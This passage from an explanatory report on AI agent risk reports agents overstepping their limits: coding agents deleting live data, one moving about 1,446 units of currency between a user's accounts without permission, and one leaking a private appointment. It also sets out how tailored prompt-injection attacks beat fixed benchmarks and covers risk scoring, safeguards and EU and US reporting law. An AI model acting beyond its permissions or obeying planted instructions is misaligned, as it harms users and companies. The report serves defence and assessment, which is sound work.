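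An example shows how this lowers the total. Suppose that in four of 100 scenarios each attempt has a 5% chance of working, and in the other 96 no attempt works. The average rate is 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. After 15 attempts, an attacker has a 54% chance of success in each of the four weak scenarios and none elsewhere, so the overall figure is 2.1%, close to what Anthropic measured. However long the attacker keeps trying, the figure can't go above 4%, while the formula's result approaches 100%.

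An average across 14 scenarios offers a company limited reassurance because the company runs its own agent. An attacker who makes 200 attempts will almost certainly succeed if the support agent is like the weak one, but may fail every time if it is like the others. The average doesn't show which kind of agent the company has, so the company would learn more by testing its own agent with its own tools.

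The formula can also give too low a result, because attackers learn from each failure. In the competition, successes against several models came faster after participants had made a few thousand attempts, perhaps because someone found a working approach and others reused it. But Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make an attacker easier to detect. The support company could block anyone who sends three suspicious tickets, though the same person could open a new account.

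Attacks on different companies aren't independent either. If a planted message fools one company's agent, it has a better than average chance of fooling another company's agent that runs on the same model. There may be no takeovers anywhere in most weeks, and then hundreds in a single week.

### Why old attacks flatter new models

A model trained to resist every attack in a published test can still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI demonstrated this early, in January 2025 tests that are now mainly of historical interest. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, to test an agent running an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

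The testers developed their attacks on some of the office tasks and measured the results on others, so the attacks were not simply tuned to the test questions. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, though nobody had designed them for those.

An attack's success rate also depends on which model it originally beat. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked against Opus 4.5. A collection made up mostly of attacks that beat weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

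Anthropic also says fixed tests can give "a false sense of security". It has retired an older benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Even so, one of its newer results may overstate how well Opus 5 resists attacks. In the coding test, Shade had practised on earlier models and then applied what it had learned to the latest ones, so the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% might partly reflect outdated attacks. The computer-use result is more convincing in this respect, because Anthropic let Shade optimise its attacks directly on the test scenarios.

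The security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a tailored attack worked 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. A test commissioned by Anthropic had found a success rate of zero for the same model and safeguards, across 72 scenarios run ten times each.

Both results can be right: the commissioned test shows that the usual attacks have become very unlikely to work, but a specialist could still succeed with a new one. The drop in the usual attacks' success matters because most attackers probably reuse what they find. Shortly after the release of Opus 5, The Decoder wrote that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

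A single success rate also doesn't show how serious each successful attack would be. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was easy and dangerous, since it could enable a conventional cyberattack, while stealing a large amount of data was harder. An agent that resists 99% of attacks may still pose a serious risk if the remaining 1% are all thefts.

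### What real attackers do

Nobody runs a competition for real attackers. Laboratory tests put planted text in front of an agent and measure only whether it obeys.

Scanning public web pages can show how often people plant instructions for AI agents outside the laboratory. However, some of these pages may be jokes, researchers' demonstrations or website owners' attempts to keep agents away, rather than attacks. Alibaba Cloud's message to agents seems to have been partly an attempt to keep them away. Harmful pages may also get no visits from agents, or only from agents with no access worth stealing. Scans can still show whether interest is growing and what the people planting instructions want.

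Even a few pages with hidden instructions may do a lot of damage. Anthropic points out that one such instruction on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to target victims one at a time. Private channels are harder to survey, because a scan of the web would miss any instructions hidden in support tickets, emails and calendar invitations.

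Several of the largest known losses involving agents in 2025 and 2026 didn't depend on planted text. The thieves who used Drift's and Context.ai's tokens didn't need to trick an agent, and the card thieves used their own agents. EchoLeak, one of the best-known prompt injection flaws, has no known victims. Attackers may find stolen passwords and tokens easier to use because a token works every time, whereas a planted instruction might work once in 500 tries.

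The other possible explanation is that victims don't notice the attacks. A good prompt injection leaves the agent's answer looking ordinary, and attackers in the competition could often achieve this. An organisation may also have no record of what its agent read, even if its login records would show the use of a stolen password. Both explanations are probably partly true, but public information doesn't show how much each contributes.

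### Incidents with no attacker

Halamish and Tokarev's review for Cyera is the most detailed count of what goes wrong when agents act by themselves. They started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them. They then reviewed the results manually and verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of them (55%), an AI system damaged a company's working systems with no attacker involved.

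The 188 incidents that make up the 55% directly harmed working systems and involved no attacker. The other 156 may have failed either condition, so we can't conclude that attackers caused that 45%. The 55% is also a share of the incidents that Cyera verified, not of all the harm that agents do.

Cyera sorts the 188 incidents into 59 cases of poor access control or an agent exceeding its permissions, 22 cases of exposed data or passwords, and 137 cases of what it calls real-world damage. These add up to 218, 30 more than the number of incidents. Perhaps some incidents belong to more than one group, but Cyera doesn't say so. It also reports 18 cases of data loss in one place and 22 of data exposure in another.

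The text and the chart disagree about the largest group as well.

| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted services, including physical ones | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| **Total** | **137** | **138** |

The order is the same in both columns, so it's fairly safe to say that deletion was the most common kind of damage in this collection. The exact shares are less reliable, since the share for financial harm is nearly twice as high in the text as in the chart.

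Most of the deletions involved coding agents that could run commands without asking for confirmation, as at PocketOS. Cyera also includes the AWS outage. Some of the access cases were much milder. In one, a user told Claude Code to close a position in one cryptocurrency, and it moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency between the user's own accounts without permission. In another, a user reported that it had set up a new cloud project with billing. Such actions are worrying even if nobody loses money, but they shouldn't count the same as a destroyed database.

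Cyera's count also includes events that had little to do with an agent's choices. It lists the Sears exposure, although unprotected databases caused it. It also includes robotaxis that stopped in the road and stranded their passengers, though robotaxis are AI systems quite unlike an office agent.

The figures can't show whether agents delete data more often than they leak it. Cyera set out to count only incidents without attackers, which excludes most large data thefts and makes exposed data look rarer than it is. For example, the 188 would not include any of the hundreds of organisations that the Drift theft may have affected.

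Cyera sells data security, so it benefits if companies fear their own agents. That doesn't make the incidents false, and people involved in several of them have described them publicly. But Cyera decided which reports were relevant to businesses, cutting the total from 7,246 to 344, and another team might have kept half or twice as many.

### What the incident databases collect

Cyera's sources included two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. People submit reports to the database, mostly news articles, and its editors group reports about the same event into a single incident. The monitor uses software to find and classify news stories. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could have occurred.

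The human editors can read a story carefully, but they depend on someone sending it in. The automatic method covers far more news and makes different mistakes, such as listing a security firm's demonstration as a harmful incident. Both methods can miss incidents that never reached the press.

One incident can produce many reports. The PocketOS deletion led to the founder's account, replies from the hosting company and many news stories. Adding the two collections together without removing duplicates would count the deletion several times, and the most famous incidents would be overcounted the most. This is one reason why the 7,246 reports are a poor guide to the number of incidents.

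The sources are also more likely to record some kinds of harm than others. A user whose coding agent has wiped their computer may post about it the same day, partly to ask for help. A bank whose agent has been misfiling records for a month may not have noticed, and has good reasons not to disclose the problem if it has. Lost productivity is likely to be the most common harm and the least recorded, partly because the law requires organisations to report some privacy breaches but not wasted working time.

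Nobody knows what proportion of each harm becomes public, but suppose the public hears about half of all deletions and only one in 50 cases of hidden corruption. Cyera's 65 deletions would then represent 130 real ones, and its 23 cases of hidden corruption would represent 1,150. Hidden corruption, one of the least reported harms, would be almost nine times as common as deletion, the most reported.

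### The missing denominator

Cyera found 27 incidents from January to November 2025, and many more from December onwards. It attributes the rise to companies letting coding agents such as Claude Code and Devin work unattended. That is plausible, but the count would also rise if more agents were in use, or if people became more likely to post about agents' mistakes.

Whether agents are becoming more dangerous depends on the number of incidents relative to the amount of work they do. If incidents rose fivefold while the number of tasks rose tenfold, each task would be half as risky, even though a chart of incidents would show a steep rise. Model suppliers know roughly how many tasks their customers run, and hosting companies know how many databases agents can reach. Without those numbers, a count of 188 incidents is not enough to tell whether agents are very safe or very unsafe.

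The support company can measure how often attacks succeed better than the public can, because it can count its own tickets. At 400 a day, its agent handles 146,000 a year. If one of them leads to a takeover, the rate is one in 146,000, which sounds negligible. But if the company finds that only 20 of those tickets contained planted instructions, the attack success rate was 5%, which is very high. The company needs the rate per ticket to judge how often to expect a takeover, and the attack success rate to judge how well the agent resists planted instructions.

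## How is the likely harm assessed before an agent is put to work?

A company that has never run an agent has no record of attacks or losses to draw on, but it still has to decide what the agent may do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

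### From permissions to a decision

The assessor first lists everything the agent can read, change and send. The invented support company's agent can read every ticket, its own notes, the help pages and all 20,000 customer records. It can also change tickets and notes, and email anyone. The list has to cover everything the agent's credentials allow, which may be far more than its job requires. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, so a list based on the token's purpose would have left out the power to delete live data.

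Next, the assessor writes scenarios that say who acts, how the agent becomes involved and whom it harms. The support company might begin with four: a stranger uses a poisoned ticket to steal customer records, an employee looks up a former partner's address, a thief runs up a bill with the company's model key, and the agent deletes tickets by mistake. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends "taint tracing", or following untrusted data through every part of the system it could reach. At the support company, tracing would show that a stranger's words can pass from a ticket into the agent's notes and affect later tickets.

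The assessor then estimates how likely each scenario is. According to IMDA, harm is more likely when an agent plans its own work, has a complex task, is exposed to outside systems, comes from a supplier whose system the company can't inspect, or works with other agents. The support agent's job is fairly simple, but anyone can write to it.

It helps to estimate how badly an action could hurt someone separately from how many people it affects. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents act under risk, gives leaked passwords the same intensity whether the agent sends them to one person or a thousand, and rates the scale separately. It also considers whether anyone can restore the data and whether anyone can undo the real-world consequences. The support company could restore a deleted ticket in minutes, but that wouldn't help a customer who had already missed a flight while waiting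 for an answer.

Finally, the company decides whether to deploy the agent as planned, restrict it or do the job another way, and it can decide this separately for each kind of task. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, did this for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

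| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, changes to security or permissions | Nothing |

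This keeps most of the benefit while leaving the riskiest work to people. But none of the three questions covers whether someone might want to misuse the agent. Dayos treats a password reset as minor and fully reversible, yet the hackers who took over Instagram accounts got password resets from Meta's assistant. Even if the owner gets the account back, the thief may already have read the messages. Dayos faces less danger because its agent serves only its own staff, so a public support desk shouldn't copy these tiers unchanged.

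Sorting tasks this way also requires a complete list of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that many agents never get past the experimental phase because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. The usual solution is to restrict what the agent may do until a traditional assessment can cover it. A general-purpose agent could instead submit each plan for approval, but the paper cautions that an AI can't be held accountable for its actions as an employee can.

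The company needs to check its conclusions before launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes turning each risk into a requirement with a threshold, running the tests repeatedly under fixed conditions, and using the results to decide whether to deploy the agent, change its autonomy or roll back an update. The support company might require that the agent never opens another customer's record when tested on 500 poisoned tickets. Even if the agent passed every test, its true failure rate could still be about 0.6%.

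The company deploying an agent should set the threshold for approval before looking at the results. *agent-risk* (2026) warns that a company could otherwise choose a measure of loss, or a margin of safety, that favours approval, and it recommends declaring the decision rule first.

### Levels of impact

The quickest method comes from NIST, the US standards agency. Its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) rates a system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact is low if a failure could have a limited adverse effect on the organisation or on individuals, moderate if the effect could be serious, and high if it could be severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall level, which NIST (2004) describes as a starting point for choosing security controls.

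For the support company, confidentiality might be rated moderate because a thief could take 20,000 people's contact details and invoices. Integrity might also be rated moderate, since false notes about refunds could go unnoticed for weeks. Availability could be rated low if staff can sort tickets by hand. The overall rating would be moderate.

These ratings describe the worst a breach could do, but not how likely it is. NIST says assessors must combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities. The levels are too broad to show most improvements, since a theft of 2,000 records might also be rated moderate. An agent often connects several systems. If the support agent holds a key to a billing system rated high, the company should rate the agent high as well, whatever the ticket system's rating.

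### Estimates in money

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses risk as an amount of money, based on how often a loss is likely to happen and how much it would cost. The frequency depends on the number of attempts and the share that succeed. The cost includes immediate losses, such as staff time, and later ones, such as fines and lost customers. Analysts normally enter a range for each input and simulate many possible years, but a calculation with single numbers shows the principle.

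For the support company, the costs of one takeover are as follows.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages of idle staff | $14,400 |
| Refunds, cancelled orders and compensation during the outage | $15,000 |
| Helping the 20,000 customers whose data the attacker took | $200,000 |
| Investigating, cleaning up and rebuilding | $80,000 |
| **Total** | **$309,400** |

Assume that 20 tickets a year contain planted instructions and that each has a 2% chance of working. The company can then expect 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 successful takeovers a year, at a cost of

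0.4 × $309,400 = $123,760 a year.

The chance of at least one takeover in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. This is less than the average of 0.4 takeovers a year because a few years would have more than one.

The $123,760 is an average. The company would pay nothing in about two years out of three and at least $309,400 in the others, so the average is of little use if a bill of that size would bankrupt it.

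If the database let the agent open only the records of customers whose tickets it is handling, up to 200 at a time, helping customers would cost $2,000. A takeover would then cost $111,400, or $44,560 a year on average, so the limit would save $79,200 a year. Reducing the limit from 200 records to one would save the company only about $800 more a year, because nearly all the remaining cost comes from the outage and the investigation. It would still protect up to 199 people from data theft.

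The $309,400 is the total when a takeover causes all four costs, so it represents a bad case rather than a typical one. If only half the takeovers reached the customer records, the average cost would be $209,400.

The company could also easily count a cost twice. If it added a published figure for "the cost of a cyber security incident" to its total, it might count the lost work, the outage and the customer notices again. Savings can overlap too. Limiting access and checking outgoing emails both prevent the theft of customer records, so the company can't claim the full saving from each.

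In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to single tasks, with the aim of insuring them. They estimate a loss from the agent's logged actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance contract. Under their rule, a person should review an action only if the review would reduce the expected loss by more than the review costs. When they applied this rule to logs of 1,000 coding tasks, the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. The estimates are based on documented rules and assumptions because insurers don't yet have a history of claims involving agents.

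The same rule shows how one precaution can make another less valuable. Having someone spend 30 seconds checking each of 400 emails a day, at $60 an hour, would cost the support company $73,000 a year. Without the record limit, a perfect check would save $80,000 a year by preventing data theft, so it would be just worthwhile. With the limit, it would save only $800 a year, and the reviewers' time would be more useful on refunds and deletions.

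Xu and colleagues multiply the other parts of an action's risk score by how irreversible the action is, so an action that only reads data scores zero. This works for the kinds of loss they want to insure, but it would be a mistake in a privacy assessment, because an agent can cause harm just by reading data, as when an employee has it look up a former partner's address.

### Scores for software flaws

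Security teams often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. The assessor records how an attacker could reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do anything. Version 4.0 rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems, which is useful for assessing agents because they have access to many other systems.

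CVSS scores involve judgement, even though they look objective. EchoLeak received scores of both 9.3 and 7.5 for the same flaw under an earlier version of CVSS. The system also doesn't account for the number of customer records or the cost of an outage. It works best when there is a specific flaw to fix, but a poisoned ticket can succeed even if every program works as its developers intended.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has extended CVSS to agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The current version is dated 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent can make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. A flaw that exposes a database is already harmful in a reporting tool, but an agent might also read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

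The formula has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (agent factors ÷ 10) × threat

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation.

The threat value is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the danger is only theoretical. The mitigation value is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assessor scores each of ten agent factors as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the scores. The support agent might score as follows.

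| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Sends email without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | Can read and write, but has only three tools |
| Control by natural language | 1 | The wording of a ticket affects which tools it uses |
| Use of context | 0.5 | Consults one customer's record and the help pages |
| Unpredictability | 1 | May handle identical tickets differently, with few safeguards |
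| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs are incomplete |
| Memory | 1 | Keeps notes for later tickets |
| Changing identity | 0 | Always uses the same account |
| Other agents | 0.5 | Passes refunds to one billing agent |
| Self-modification | 0 | Can't change its instructions or tools |
| **Total** | **6** | |

Suppose the ticket system has a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 and a working demonstration exists. The uplift is 3 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.746, which brings the score to 8.7 if the company has no useful safeguards. This is high but below the critical threshold of 9.0. Partial safeguards would lower the score to 7.3, which is also high, and strong ones would lower it to 5.9, which is medium.

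AIVSS is most useful when a flaw's AIVSS score is much higher than its CVSS score. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. Patching it would do little to reduce the risk, most of which comes from the agent's powers, so a company should restrict those powers.

The mitigation value is harder to defend. Even the worst flaw scores only 8.3 with partial safeguards, so an assessor can take any flaw off the critical list by deciding that a mediocre filter counts as "partial". OWASP tells assessors to assume no mitigation unless they can show otherwise, and describes the 0.67 value as provisional.

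OWASP also warns against averaging scores or treating 9.7 as worse than 9.4, because the scores give only an order. That is good advice, but the formula adds ten rough ratings, which treats half a point for opacity as equal to half a point for autonomy.

### Analysing how the parts work together

The six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method common in aviation. The assessor starts from losses that would be unacceptable and works back to the actions that could cause them. The method is designed to find accidents in which each part works properly but the combination is dangerous. The agencies also recommend a security version, STPA-Sec, and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents.

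*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, and there is no attacker.

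To prevent this, the assessor lists the people the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so the possible losses are a leak and a late notice. The assessor then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, writes requirements to prevent that behaviour, and turns the requirements into rules that software outside the model can enforce. A rule can block an action, require it, allow it automatically or make it depend on the user's confirmation. The support company could block emails that contain another customer's record, require a log entry for every record the agent opens, allow standard replies automatically, and require confirmation for refunds.

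A checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) helps assessors find dangerous actions by listing six ways an action could go wrong. For the support agent's emails, assessors might write the following.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | A customer never gets an answer |
| It is incorrect | A customer receives someone else's invoice |
| It happens at the wrong time | A warning about fraud arrives a week late |
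| It happens in the wrong order | The agent confirms a refund before anyone has approved it |
| It goes on too long | The agent and an automatic reply keep answering each other |
| It stops too soon | Only half the customers hear about an outage |

A search for attackers alone would miss most of these, though an attacker could cause any of them.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a mathematical model of the calendar agent. Software searching the model quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none within the limits of its search when they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is encouraging, but the guarantee applies only to the model. In a real system, a tool that wrongly labelled a private appointment as public would defeat the rules. Doshi and colleagues also accept that some high-stakes jobs may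 be unsuitable for any agent.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities or costs, so the assessor may end up with 50 possible accidents and no indication of which to prevent first. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as rigorous but labour-intensive. The paper uses language models to do some of the work, so it also analyses the dangers of that tool.

The differences between the methods show up when the support company limits its agent to 200 records.

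| Method | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST impact level | Moderate | Probably still moderate |
| Money | $123,760 a year | $44,560 a year |
| AIVSS | 8.7, high | 8.7, or 7.3 if the assessor counts the limit as partial mitigation; high either way |
| STPA | An email could contain another customer's record | The same danger, but with far fewer records at risk |

The company could sensibly use STPA to find the dangers and then compare the remedies in monetary terms. CVSS and AIVSS are more useful for deciding which software flaws to fix first.

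### Matching precautions to harms

No single precaution deals with all four harms.

| Precaution | Harms it mainly reduces | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | Privacy breaches, and incidents that spread to other systems | Stop an attacker from misusing the access that remains |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Service disruption and privacy breaches | Help if reviewers approve everything |
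| Spending limits | Productivity losses from wasted computing | Keep the agent running after a thief has used up the limit |
| Backups | Service disruption and destroyed work | Recover data from a thief |
| Logs | All four, by making incidents quicker to find and investigate | Stop an attack unless someone or something is watching them |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest making these work better by issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and by holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also suggest giving an agent few powers at first, adding more as evaluations justify it, and taking powers away after failures. The support company could let its agent draft replies for a month before allowing it to send any.

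Narrow access can be difficult to set up because someone has to write the rules. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentGuardian* that nobody can list every acceptable input for an agent that recommends trips. Their system monitors the agent during a trial period and learns which inputs and sequences of actions are normal. This assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial, and the system could well block a legitimate request it hasn't seen before. The support company has an easier task, since it can match the customer number on the ticket to the one on the record.

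### How well tested are the precautions?

Truong-Le and colleagues also reviewed defences and found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairings. Protection was strong in 32 of the tested pairings, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means that the safeguard dealt with the cause of the attack and left the attack little chance of success under the test's assumptions.

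Nobody has tested the other 382 pairings, so we don't know how well they work, and it would be wrong to say that 95% of safeguards fail. A company that picks a safeguard from this literature has less than a 50% chance of finding a test of it against the attack the company is worried about. Only about one test in nine showed strong protection.

Some of those strong results may also be too optimistic. Baek and colleagues found that researchers had rarely tested defences against attackers who adapt to them.

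The review counted 452 separate safeguards.

| Purpose | Number |
|---|---|
| Prevent an attack | 247 |
| Detect it | 141 |
| Contain the damage | 48 |
| Repair what the attacker changed | 14 |
| Recover afterwards | 2 |

These categories are rough. The two reviewers agreed on a safeguard's purpose 69% of the time before they settled their differences. The review defines recovery to include logging and audit trails but also lists audit logging under detection, so the figure of two probably understates how much advice exists. The review covers research on agents and leaves out decades of experience with ordinary backups.

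The support company can find plenty of advice on keeping planted instructions out, but there seems to be very little tested advice on removing a false note from an agent's memory. So the $8,000 for cleaning the memory and add-ons may be one of the least reliable figures in its $80,000 estimate.

Narrow access depends less on this evidence than a filter does, because the database enforces the limit whatever the model does. Abaev and colleagues cite research in which strict rules on tool use cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. The company still has to test that the limit works, because a badly configured database could release everything.

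### Do invented probabilities help?

The support company's figures of 20 attacks and a 2% success rate are both guesses. Multiplying them by $309,400 gives a result that looks precise to the nearest $10, so a manager may take it more seriously than it deserves. The table shows how the costs change if the success rate is wrong by a factor of ten. An equal error in the number of attacks would have the same effect.

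| Success rate per attempt | Expected takeovers a year | Yearly cost with 20,000 records | Yearly cost with 200 records | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.04 | $12,376 | $4,456 | $7,920 |
| 2% | 0.4 | $123,760 | $44,560 | $79,200 |
| 20% | 4 | $1,237,600 | $445,600 | $792,000 |

The chance of at least one takeover in a year ranges from 4% to 99%. Published test results don't rule out either figure for an agent nobody has tested, so the $123,760 figure is nearly useless as a forecast.

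When the company compares ways to reduce the cost of the same event, it can rank them correctly even if its numbers are wrong. The record limit cuts the cost of a takeover by 64% in every row, so a precaution that cut it by 30% would always come second.

Rankings of different events are less reliable. For example, the agent might also delete something important by mistake once a year, at a cost of $29,400 in wages and lost business. If 2% of takeover attempts succeed, takeovers are the bigger problem, but if only 0.2% succeed, the deletions are. Even a carefully built ranking may be only slightly better than chance. Xu and colleagues tested their risk score on 5,000 coding tasks. Given one task that failed and one that succeeded, the score would rank the failed task higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

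The company can avoid some of this uncertainty by working out how often takeovers would have to happen for a precaution to pay for itself. If the record limit costs $20,000 a year to build and maintain, and saves $198,000 per takeover, it breaks even at about one takeover every ten years. The company then only has to judge whether takeovers are likely to happen more often than that, rather than choose between 2% and 3%.

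*agent-risk* handles missing evidence similarly, by using ranges for unknown outcomes when making the decision. For the support company, the range includes cases in which the limit isn't worth its cost. The company would waste about $12,000 a year on the limit if the success rate were 0.2%, but without the limit it would lose about $772,000 a year if the rate were 20%, and its customers would lose much more of their privacy. Because the potential losses are so much larger without the limit, the company should restrict the agent before it handles its first ticket.

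## When must an incident be reported, and how is its severity graded?

Before the support company deploys its agent, it can rate the possible harm however it likes. If someone takes over the agent, the company also has to apply the thresholds in the law. Each reporting law covers a type of harm, such as a risk to people's privacy or hours of lost service, and requires an organisation to tell an authority by a deadline if the harm is serious enough. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws without agents in mind. A theft of customer records is reportable whether or not the thief used an agent, but it can be unclear who has to report what an agent did.

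### The European rules

Four EU laws matter most. The GDPR covers personal data. The NIS2 Directive covers cyber security in sectors such as energy, health and digital services, and member states apply it through their own laws. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance, and the AI Act covers AI systems. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
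|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it; if the risk to people is high, they must also hear without undue delay |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | A "significant" incident, which causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
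| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A "major" incident, such as malicious access that could lead to data loss, or a failure of critical services that passes two further thresholds | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and 24 hours after becoming aware at the latest; further reports follow |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | A "serious" incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

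NIS2's general test leaves a lot to judgement, but the Commission has set exact figures for some digital businesses. A cloud provider must report an incident if it makes a service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or costs the provider more than €500,000 or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. DORA's further thresholds include downtime of more than two hours, costs above €100,000, and effects on more than 10% of a service's clients.

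The AI Act's reporting duty doesn't apply yet. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. An agent that sorts support tickets for a shop is in none of these, so its provider would probably have nothing to report under Article 73 even in 2028. An agent that decided who could get a public benefit would probably be covered. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the act but aren't necessarily high-risk.

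Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cyber security breach involving the model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. One part has become law and another is still under negotiation, so it is easy to mistake a proposal for a current rule.

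The part on AI became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to the dates above.

The part on data and cyber security would extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach to the data protection authority from 72 to 96 hours. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains that organisations would also report fewer breaches, because they would have to tell the authority only about those that pose a high risk to people, rather than any that pose some risk. The same high-risk threshold already applies to telling the people affected.

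The extra day would help a company that is still reading its agent's logs. The higher threshold looks more questionable. Suppose a thief uses the support agent to copy only names and email addresses, which scores 2, or medium, on ENISA's formula. The company would probably have to tell the authority under the current rules, but might not have to under the proposal. The authority would then have fewer ways to notice that the same planted message had worked on 30 small companies.

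The Commission also wanted a single EU website where an organisation could report one incident under several laws. The law firm White & Case (2026) expects this to have limited impact, because it wouldn't cover some reporting duties and a company could still face proceedings in several countries over the same facts. Six governments, including France's and Germany's, argued that a shared website wouldn't fix the differences between the laws, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026).

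The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council prefers one entry point in each country and an information point for the whole EU. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported in November that no obligation had changed yet, so a company that takes 96 hours to report still misses the deadline by a day.

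### Duties in the United States and Australia

No single US federal law covers all four harms. Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires substantial incidents to be reported within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but these requirements do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect.

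Every US state has its own law on reporting breaches of personal data. Many of these laws apply only if a thief gets a name together with something like a social security number, or a bank account number and its access code. A theft of 20,000 names, email addresses and invoices could therefore be reportable across the EU but not in much of the United States.

California also requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, so an ordinary theft through a support agent would be far below its threshold.

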